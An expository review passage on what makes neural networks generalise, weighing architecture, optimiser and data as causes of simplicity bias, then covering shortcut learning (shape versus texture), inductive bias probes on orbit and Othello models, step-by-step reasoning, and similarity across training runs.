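Suppose a developer wants the classifier of red circles and blue squares to use shape instead of colour. They could change the network's components, the way they train it, or the pictures. Which change will work depends on where the preference for colour comes from. The same is true of simplicity bias, the general preference for simple functions. Wilson thinks simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights, which would make the architecture the main cause. Vardi's survey emphasises the optimiser. The data matter too, because a preference for simple functions helps only if a simple function fits them.

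### What networks with random weights compute

Researchers can study an architecture without training it by setting the weights at random and recording which function the network computes. The probabilities of the different functions under this procedure form the prior over functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this prior for small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew the weights 100 million times and found that simple functions were far more probable than complex ones. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

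They wrote each function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and scored the string's complexity with a measure from Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by reusing patterns that have already appeared. A repetitive string such as 010101… scores lower than one without any pattern. They used this measure in place of Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly.

A preference for simple functions has to be very strong to have much effect, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of each one shrinks roughly as 2^(−*K*), so the two effects cancel. The table shows the total probability of all functions at three levels of complexity, in arbitrary units, for different strengths of bias:

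| Complexity *K* | Number of functions | Total with no bias | Total if each has 2^(−0.8*K*) | Total if each has 2^(−*K*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 million | 16 | 1 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1 billion | 64 | 1 |

With the full bias, a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With the slightly weaker bias, the total probability of functions at each level of complexity grows by a factor of a million for every 100 units of complexity, so a random network is far more likely to compute a complex function.

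To find out whether this bias matters after training, Mingard and colleagues weakened it. They used networks in which each unit applies a nonlinear activation function called tanh to its input, squeezing any number into the range from −1 to 1. In these networks, drawing the starting weights from a wider range makes complex functions more likely. When they increased the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that wasn't enough to offset the larger number of complex functions.

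They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, until the networks made no mistakes on those, and tested them on the rest. The networks with large starting weights did much worse when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Larger networks trained on MNIST (pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 also generalised worse with larger starting weights.

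Large starting weights could also have done harm by interfering with the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues have good evidence against this for the small networks, because they predicted the result of training without modelling the optimiser. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^*m* of fitting *m* random training examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. For each level of complexity, they calculated this probability from the best functions at that level and multiplied it by the level's prior. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of networks trained with a version of SGD, for both sizes of starting weights.

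This is strong evidence that the architecture and starting weights explain why such networks generalise at all. Mingard and colleagues treat improving a network that already generalises as a separate question, and they expect the optimiser to matter more there.

### Activation functions and other components

The bias also depends on a network's components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks with two inputs and drew each network's output as a greyscale image. Networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produced smooth images regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With tanh or sine activations, more layers or larger weights made the images much more complex.

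Some standard components of modern networks also favour simple functions, including layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, and residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer. Multiplying internal signals, as transformers do in their attention layers, has the opposite effect. The network's width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards slow or fast waves. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

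Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues suggest that components such as ReLU became popular partly because their bias towards simple functions suits real data. If so, the networks in common use prefer simple functions partly because developers selected components with that bias.

They also tested an untrained language model, GPT-2, by drawing random weights 1,000 times and generating 100 tokens each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive, as Goldblum and colleagues had already found. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. The test shows that transformers start with a similar bias, but it doesn't measure how much of that bias remains after training on trillions of words.

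### Guess and check

If the preference for simple functions comes mostly from the architecture, changing the optimiser should have little effect on how well networks generalise. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with a method they called guess and check, in which they drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. With few training examples, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. The result supported the "volume hypothesis" that solutions which generalise well take up much more of the space of weights than solutions that don't.

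Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reproduced the comparison with 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7, and got an average accuracy of 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. But they found that the comparison was flawed because Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once the network gets the training pictures right. If the correct label's score leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, but if it leads by 10, the loss is only 0.00005. SGD then has almost nothing left to reduce, and in effect stops.

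With standard starting weights, SGD kept improving after it had fitted the training pictures, and its accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check did no better with these weights, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD improved almost all of them.

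They then varied the size of the networks to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser. If a change affects random and trained networks alike, the architecture is probably responsible, and if it affects only trained networks, the cause is probably the optimiser. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD but not when sampled at random, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser. They attributed the effect of depth to the architecture, because extra layers made random networks worse and usually made trained ones worse too. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, because they could use at most 32 training examples.

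### What theorists can prove

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on a network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a network's layers combine into a single table of numbers and the task is to recover a hidden table from partial measurements. The hidden table is simple in that it has low rank. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, the second row must end with 6.

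As a network gets wider, the entries of a random table become nearly independent, so fitting the first three numbers gives almost no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check then does no better than ignoring the data, at least with tanh and similar activation functions. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent succeeds in one such case, so the optimiser is essential there. As a network gets deeper, random tables get closer to rank one, and guess and check approaches perfect generalisation. The proof for depth assumes that the hidden table has rank one and that the layers have no activation function.

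A newer proof favours the architecture. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width *W* and depth *D*, with weights drawn at random from all the settings that fit *n* training examples. If a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* can explain the data, the error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most about

*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*

leaving out constants and logarithms. With *W* = 1,000, *D* = 10, *w* = 10 and *d* = 3, the top of the fraction is 300,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. The reason is that a large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways, so these settings make up most of the ones that fit. The guarantee weakens but can survive when some of the training labels are wrong.

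The proofs don't contradict each other. Madhow and Wang's bound grows with the width of the large network, so for a fixed amount of data it guarantees nothing about a very wide network. Alexander and colleagues' proof about width also doesn't cover ReLU.

### The effect of more data

Guess and check soon becomes impractical, because even with two classes each extra training example roughly halves the chance that an arbitrary function fits. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this problem with a method from physics, the Wang-Landau algorithm. It explores the space of weights and estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. To make this feasible, they used small networks in which most or all of the weights could be only +1 or −1. These are the results for their basic network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a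 set of clothing pictures:

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The "random" result here is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. In this design and two others, the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the amount of data increased. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. They think this explains why Peleg and Hein disagreed with a study by Yang and co-authors, who used much more data and found that typical random solutions often matched or beat trained ones.

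That conclusion depends partly on how one measures the advantage. On MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the optimiser became more important. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The experiment supports a shift towards the architecture, but less consistently than the difference in accuracy suggests.

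### Learning rate and batch size

Developers change the settings of gradient descent more often than they replace it. The work on the edge of stability showed that the learning rate limits how sharply curved a solution can be. Peleg and Hein also cite a study by Andriushchenko and co-authors in which large steps led SGD to learn low-rank features, which vary in only a few independent directions.

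Batch size can also matter. Pakman and colleagues' basic network, trained on 600 MNIST images, reached 88.5% accuracy when every step used all the images and 81.7% with batches of 60. On Fashion-MNIST the difference was less than one percentage point. The noise from small batches doesn't seem essential to generalisation, since other researchers have matched SGD by using all the data at every step and adding explicit regularisation.

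Changing the optimiser usually affects how well a network generalises more than whether it does. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an image network trained with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients. The results differed, but every version generalised far better than a linear model. This fits the distinction Mingard and colleagues draw between why networks generalise at all and why some generalise better than others.

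### Structure in the data

Most possible tasks don't have simple right answers. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there aren't enough short programs to produce the rest. But Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets are far more structured than random ones. When Mingard and colleagues replaced some MNIST labels with wrong ones, the advantage of the networks with the stronger simplicity bias shrank as the labels became less orderly.

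The data can also determine which rule a network learns, even if its bias stays the same. For example, a language model might have to turn statements into questions. Changing "The dog can bark" to "Can the dog bark?" fits two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "can" or "is") to the front. The other moves the main clause's auxiliary, which requires a hierarchical analysis of the sentence. For "The dog that can bark is old", only the second rule gives "Is the dog that can bark old?" A training set with enough sentences like this one favours the hierarchical rule. If the set contains only short sentences that fit both rules, the model's bias determines which one it learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) attributes hierarchical generalisation in language models, which it describes as unstable, to their training data.

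The data are the easiest cause for a developer to change, if the developer knows which rules the data fail to distinguish. In the toy case, adding red squares labelled by shape would make colour an unreliable cue without any change to the network.

### Simple by which measure?

So far "simple" has meant several things, including compressible, smooth and low in rank. Teney and colleagues compared three measures on random networks: the average frequency of the waves that make up a function, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well its outputs compress. The three were closely correlated, and Mingard and colleagues got similar results with other measures.

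But the measures can give different results for the same function. The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A one-line program can compute it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Yet changing any single input changes the output, so it is as complex as possible when measured by frequency. Parity is hard for standard networks to learn, which suggests that their bias is closer to smoothness than to short programs. The measures also don't capture some differences between architectures, as Teney and colleagues found when networks with different activation functions produced visibly different patterns.

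Pakman and colleagues raise a related objection to the volume hypothesis. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the task, so no region of weight space is good in itself. If the right answers came from a complicated rule, the regions full of simple functions would contain mostly bad solutions. They therefore regard simplicity bias as the more basic explanation. Good solutions take up a large volume as a consequence of that bias when the task is simple.

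### Tasks that need a different bias

Teney and colleagues tested networks on tasks where the usual bias towards simple functions should make generalising harder. The networks received several whole numbers, and the right answer depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the answer changes more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network fit the training data for all three versions but generalised only on the easiest. Some networks with other activation functions generalised on all three once the researchers adjusted a multiplier that made the preferred functions more complex. The harder versions needed a larger multiplier. Some activation functions failed at every setting, so the right level of complexity wasn't enough for a network to generalise.

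The same adjustment also changed which cue a network used. In another experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and a coloured band, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with a small multiplier relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate multiplier were best at reading the digit, and those with larger multipliers were worse at it. This is direct evidence that a developer can change which cue a network relies on by changing the architecture, although finding the right setting required a test in which the cues disagreed.

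*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes distrusting very simple solutions to difficult problems. If engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a trivial solution that seems to work probably relies on something superficial. One can look for such solutions by checking whether a network with very little capacity can do the task.

### How to apportion the causes in a large language model

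Most of these experiments used small networks and a few hundred examples or fewer. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity. Guess and check can't test this, because nobody could draw random weights until a language model happened to predict text well.

A practical alternative would be to train many language models from scratch and vary all three causes independently. Researchers could use two activation functions, two sizes of starting weights, two learning rates, two batch sizes and three training sets. The sets would differ only in the share of sentences that distinguish the two rules for forming questions, for instance none, 0.1% or 1%. That makes 48 combinations, or 240 training runs with five random seeds each. The researchers would then measure how often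 each model followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences where the rules disagree. They would compare models at the same training loss, since otherwise a model might differ only because it had learned less.

The effect of one factor might depend on another, so the results might not give each a fixed share of the preference. Suppose that changing the activation function raised the use of the hierarchical rule from 20% to 60% when the training set contained no distinguishing sentences, but that every model used the rule 95% of the time when 1% of the sentences were distinguishing. The architecture would then matter a lot with the first training set and not at all with the second. Researchers would need to report such interactions and repeat the experiment with larger models and more text, since Pakman and colleagues found that the balance can shift as data increase. They would also need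 to test several pairs of rules, because a change that favours the hierarchical rule for questions could have no effect on a preference for colour over shape.

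## Do models learn general rules or collections of shortcuts?

A model that gets every training example right may have learned the rule its developers intended, or it may have learned a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. Researchers can find out which it learned by testing it on inputs where the two rules give different answers.

### Shape and texture

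In the best-known test of this kind, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*) used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to turn photographs into 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among answers that named either the shape's category or the texture's, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, chose it 22.1% of the time.

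The training data had made texture a workable shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. These networks still had the right label, out of 1,000, among their top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. When the researchers repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting, texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50's shape score rose to 81%, so the same architecture could learn to rely on texture or shape, depending on the training data.

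Later models score higher on these images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape scores between 53% and 74% for models that answer questions about pictures. Changing the prompt moved one model's score between 49% and 72%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger image model, which scored 87% according to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023). Google's image generator Imagen, adapted to classify pictures, reached 99%.

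A higher score doesn't always mean that a model is better at recognising shapes. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before showing them to an ordinary classifier that had scored 60%. Its score rose steadily as they added blur, and they conclude that blurring alone can account for Imagen's result.

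The low scores of 2018 are also open to question. Style transfer adds texture to the background as well as to the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted photographs did. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues point out that a model which recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one which recognises 80% and 20%. With clearer images and a different measure, they found that ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture.

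*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) avoided cue conflicts by removing one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed away. It kept only 28% when each picture was cut into a 6-by-6 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, while people kept 76%. So ResNet-50 tended to follow texture when the cues clashed, which is all a cue-conflict test measures, but it depended more on local shape in ordinary pictures.

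### The inductive bias probe

Cue-conflict tests compare one pair of cues at a time. A more ambitious question is whether a model has learned a world model, meaning the state and laws behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test for this called the inductive bias probe. They reason that the way a learner generalises from a few examples shows which inputs it treats as alike. The probe has four steps:

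1. Choose a supposed world model, which assigns every input to a state. In a board game, the inputs might be lists of moves and the states the resulting positions.
2. Make a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. In the simplest version, each state gets a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many datasets, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

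The first score, inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB), is the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction. The second, inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB), is the share of different-state pairs that get different predictions.

Take four inputs: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. The supposed world model is that only shape matters, so the states are "circle" and "square". Each dataset gives a label for the red circle and one for the blue square, which makes four equally likely datasets (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1). With so few inputs we have to compare all four, although the real probe uses only inputs left out of the fine-tuning. Four kinds of learner would get these scores:

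| How the learner answers | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the label of the example with the same shape | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the label of the example with the same colour | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always says 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The colour learner gives the two circles the same answer only when the dataset's two labels match, which is half the time. Of the four pairs with different shapes, two share a colour and always get the same answer, while the other two get different answers half the time, so D-IB is 0.25. Even the shape learner's D-IB is only 0.5, because half the datasets give circles and squares the same label. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. Here, that means doubling D-IB, and replacing R-IB with twice its value minus 1. The last two rows show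 why neither score is enough alone.

### Planets

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this with a law of gravity that also covers many other things:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

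A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted orbits very accurately. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the squared error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

For the probe, the state was each planet's mass, relative position and relative velocity. The outputs were continuous numbers, so the researchers used a more general score based on how well one prediction could be guessed from another. The model did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

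They also fine-tuned it to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. A simple method that copied the force from the most similar known states did well with the same amount of data, so the task was feasible.

Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so distance had no effect. When they ran the search on the simple method's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

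Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each slice of the data. A sceptic could discount the formulas, since a search program will return some formula for any set of bad predictions. The bad predictions are stronger evidence, because they show that a model can forecast orbits almost perfectly without being able to predict forces from what it has learned.

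### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues ran the yes-or-no version of the probe on two simpler worlds. In one, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. The other is Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over any opposing discs trapped between their own. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move. On the five-position line every network's top choice was always legal, and in Othello it was legal at least 99.2% of the time. The rescaled probe scores were much less impressive:

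| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not trained on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

LSTM and Mamba-2 are designs that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. Learning to play Othello didn't make the transformer any better at giving the same treatment to two move sequences that lead to the same board, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

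One explanation is that the networks grouped boards by their legal next moves, which is all the training task required. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

The low D-IB has another possible explanation. The probe gives every board a random label, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two that have little in common. A network that represented the board perfectly, square by square, might still tend to predict similar labels for similar boards, which would lower its D-IB. The low R-IB is harder to explain away, because the same board should get the same prediction however the players reached it.

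Training on moves also helped with more natural questions about the board. After further training to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So it had learned something reusable about the board, even if it didn't rely on the board in the way the probe requires.

### Boards inside the network

Researchers who look inside Othello networks have found much stronger evidence of a world model. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves. A second network could decode the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that when the researchers edited those activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This is good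 evidence that Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, and that a simple linear readout can recover these labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

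Accuracy can be misleading here, because much of the board is easy to work out from the list of moves, and only flipping the discs takes real calculation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the readout with a board on which discs are never flipped. If that board were right about 87.5% of squares, there would be 12.5 percentage points left to gain. The linear readout was 99% accurate and gained 92% of those points, so the network does keep track of flipped discs.

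These findings are compatible with the low probe scores. The edits to the activations show that Othello-GPT uses the board for the task it was trained on, while the probe measures whether a network relies on the board when it learns a new task from a hundred examples. A network could do the first without the second. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis in which Othello-GPT seemed to compute the board with a "bag of heuristics" (many narrow rules) rather than one procedure.

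### Changing the training set-up

Other researchers blame the way Vafa and colleagues presented the orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the model had no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

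Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer ordinary numbers instead. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the training inputs to make the model more robust. The model then predicted orbits well, but it still didn't consistently learn Newton's law. When it was given 100 past positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it was given only two, the reverse was true.

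The physics suggests why two positions made such a difference. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which comes from the force, while a model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue it. Fitting an ellipse also worked better on the training task, since the models with long inputs made more accurate long-range predictions.

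This reply weakens any claim that transformers can't learn Newton's law, but it doesn't refute all of the original finding. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, in which every sun had the same pull. They looked for the force in the activations but didn't run the inductive bias probe, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian model would use the force in a new task.

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) used a stricter test. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Here, a cell's next colour depended on its present colour and how many of its eight neighbours were black. That makes 18 possible situations, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules. The models trained on half of them. They were then given eight frames produced by a rule they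 had not trained on and had to predict the next eight, getting all 512 cells right.

A standard convolutional network got 96.3% of the cells right but completed only 18.9% of the sequences. A small transformer completed 25.8%. It had trouble connecting each situation with its outcome one frame later. When Guo and Liu gave the transformer each cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame along with the cell itself, it completed 99.9%. The standard models had not learned the exact rule, despite their high cell accuracy, and a small change to the flow of information fixed this.

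### When models reason in steps

Language models can also solve problems by writing out their reasoning. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (October 2026), Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari examine when training leads a model to work in steps it can recombine, and when it leads the model to match the whole problem to familiar patterns. They argue that this depends on how much of the earlier text affects each new token.

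If each step depends only on the last few tokens, many solutions share the same steps. Suppose a solution passes through ten stages with three possible states at each, and any state can lead to any other at the next stage. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible solutions but only 81 different steps. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if training solutions are drawn at random, the average number needed to cover all the steps in 95% of solutions is at most the number of steps divided by 0.05, or 1,620 here. A model that learns the steps can then combine them into solutions it has never seen, including longer ones.

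They tested this by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations such as −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122. All the worked solutions listed the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides"), but some also showed the equation after every operation. Models trained to write out the equation each time got 97.3% of answers right. Models that never wrote it out got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of models that gave the answer with no working. The models that always wrote out the equation also stayed accurate on problems as long as the longest in the training data, and their accuracy fell substantially only on longer ones.

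The researchers then inserted random operations into the working, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver could undo. At the highest rate of interference, the models that wrote out every equation gave 190 correct answers and those that never did gave 428. The models that wrote out every equation built on whichever one came last, so one mistake carried over into later steps. The others often reached the right answer through wrong working, even without interference (16.6% of their correct answers). This suggests that they were matching the problem as a whole and that the written steps had little effect on their answers.

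Larger models seem to work partly in steps on ordinary problems. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B see only the question and the last 70 tokens it had written. It kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on school maths problems, even though correct solutions were around a thousand tokens long. When it could see 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead of the most recent ones, it solved none of the problems.

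### Computer-checked proofs

In 2026 frontier models also produced long proofs that solved open mathematical problems, and computers have checked these proofs step by step. The models can't have memorised proofs that nobody had written, and a shortcut that only produces plausible text would fail the check. The proofs therefore show that AI systems can build very long chains of valid reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

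Checked proofs are weaker evidence of how the model finds each step. If a model guesses the next step correctly half the time, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row is practically zero. But if a checker rejects wrong steps and the model can try each one 20 times, it will find a valid step about 999,999 times in a million, and its chance of finishing the proof is about 99.9%. Real proof search is harder than this, since a valid step can lead nowhere. Still, the proof would be just as correct if the model had found it with unreliable rules of thumb. The general rules that guarantee correctness are in the checker, and a model that succeeds with one might do much worse on problems where nothing can check its steps.

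### A matter of degree

Nadgir and colleagues treat pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as two ends of a spectrum, and heuristics and rules seem to lie on a similar one. The 18-row table in the cellular automaton is a collection of special cases, but once every row is correct, it is also the general rule. Some of Guo and Liu's improved networks missed just one rare row, which caused their few remaining errors.

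Whether something counts as a general rule also depends on the range of inputs. Kepler's ellipses work for any single planet around a sun but would fail if a second large body pulled the planet off course, while Newton's law would still apply. The rotation that small networks use for modular addition works for every pair of numbers they can receive. The language models that decoded ciphers better when the answer was a likely sentence were in between, because their method mostly worked but they were biased towards familiar text.

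The two spectra differ, though, because a step that depends on only a few recent tokens can itself be a shortcut. A model that combines such steps correctly will still combine their errors. More useful questions are how far beyond the training data a model's method keeps working, and whether the model uses the same method throughout.

Researchers can settle this in a particular case by naming the rule and the most likely shortcut in advance, then testing where their predictions differ. For Othello, they could fine-tune a network on a few examples of a natural question about the board, such as which colour holds more corners. They could then test it on different boards that have the same legal moves, reaching each board through several orders of play. If the network used the board, its answers would depend on the corners rather than the order of moves, and editing the board state represented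 in its activations would change its answers to match. If it used the shortcut, it would tend to confuse boards that have the same legal moves.

For the planets, the missing experiment is to run the inductive bias probe on Liu and colleagues' two-position model. Researchers could fine-tune the model on a few true forces, then test its force predictions at distances far outside its training range. If the predicted force fell to a quarter whenever the distance doubled, the model would have learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. If its predictions were accurate only at familiar distances, the force in its activations would be part of a method for continuing orbits. Either experiment would need several training runs, since a model trained again on the same data might learn a different method.

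## Do separate training runs produce the same kind of model?

A claim about models in general, such as "image networks prefer colour to shape", is useful only if it still holds after retraining. Two runs with the same design and data can still differ because the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Separate runs are very similar in some respects and very different in others.

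### Diffusion models that draw the same picture

Diffusion models, which turn noise into images, show some of the most striking agreement between training runs. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on CIFAR-10 with different architectures and training methods. When the models started from the same noise, with no randomness added afterwards, they produced nearly identical images.

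Diffusion models trained separately on the same small training set turned the same noise into the same pictures because they had memorised the training images. With more training data, their outputs at first differed, then began to match again as the models learned to generate new images. At each step, a diffusion model estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more like a real one. For a given source of images there is only one correct estimate, so models that learn it well turn the same noise into the same picture.

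Two older kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, showed no such agreement. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GANs and VAEs capture the distribution the images come from less well than diffusion models do. Another possible reason is that a GAN's training doesn't determine which noise should produce which picture, so even two perfect GANs could disagree. Diffusion models may therefore be a special case. Similarly, training on red circles and blue squares doesn't determine the right answer for a red square, so there is less reason to expect separate runs to agree on it.

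### Comparing two networks' neighbours

Researchers compare two networks by their representations, the lists of activations that each network computes for its inputs. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because the fifth unit in one has no particular connection with the fifth unit in the other. One common method is to take each input, find the *k* inputs whose representations are closest to it in each network, and calculate how much the two sets of neighbours overlap.

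For example, we can compare two networks on pictures of a cat, a dog, a car and a bus, with *k* = 1. In both networks the cat is closest to the dog, the dog to the cat, and the car to the bus. The first network puts the bus closest to the car, but the second puts it closest to the dog. Three neighbours out of four match, so the score is 0.75. Unrelated networks would score about 0.33, since each picture has three possible neighbours.

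Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure on 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak models did. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

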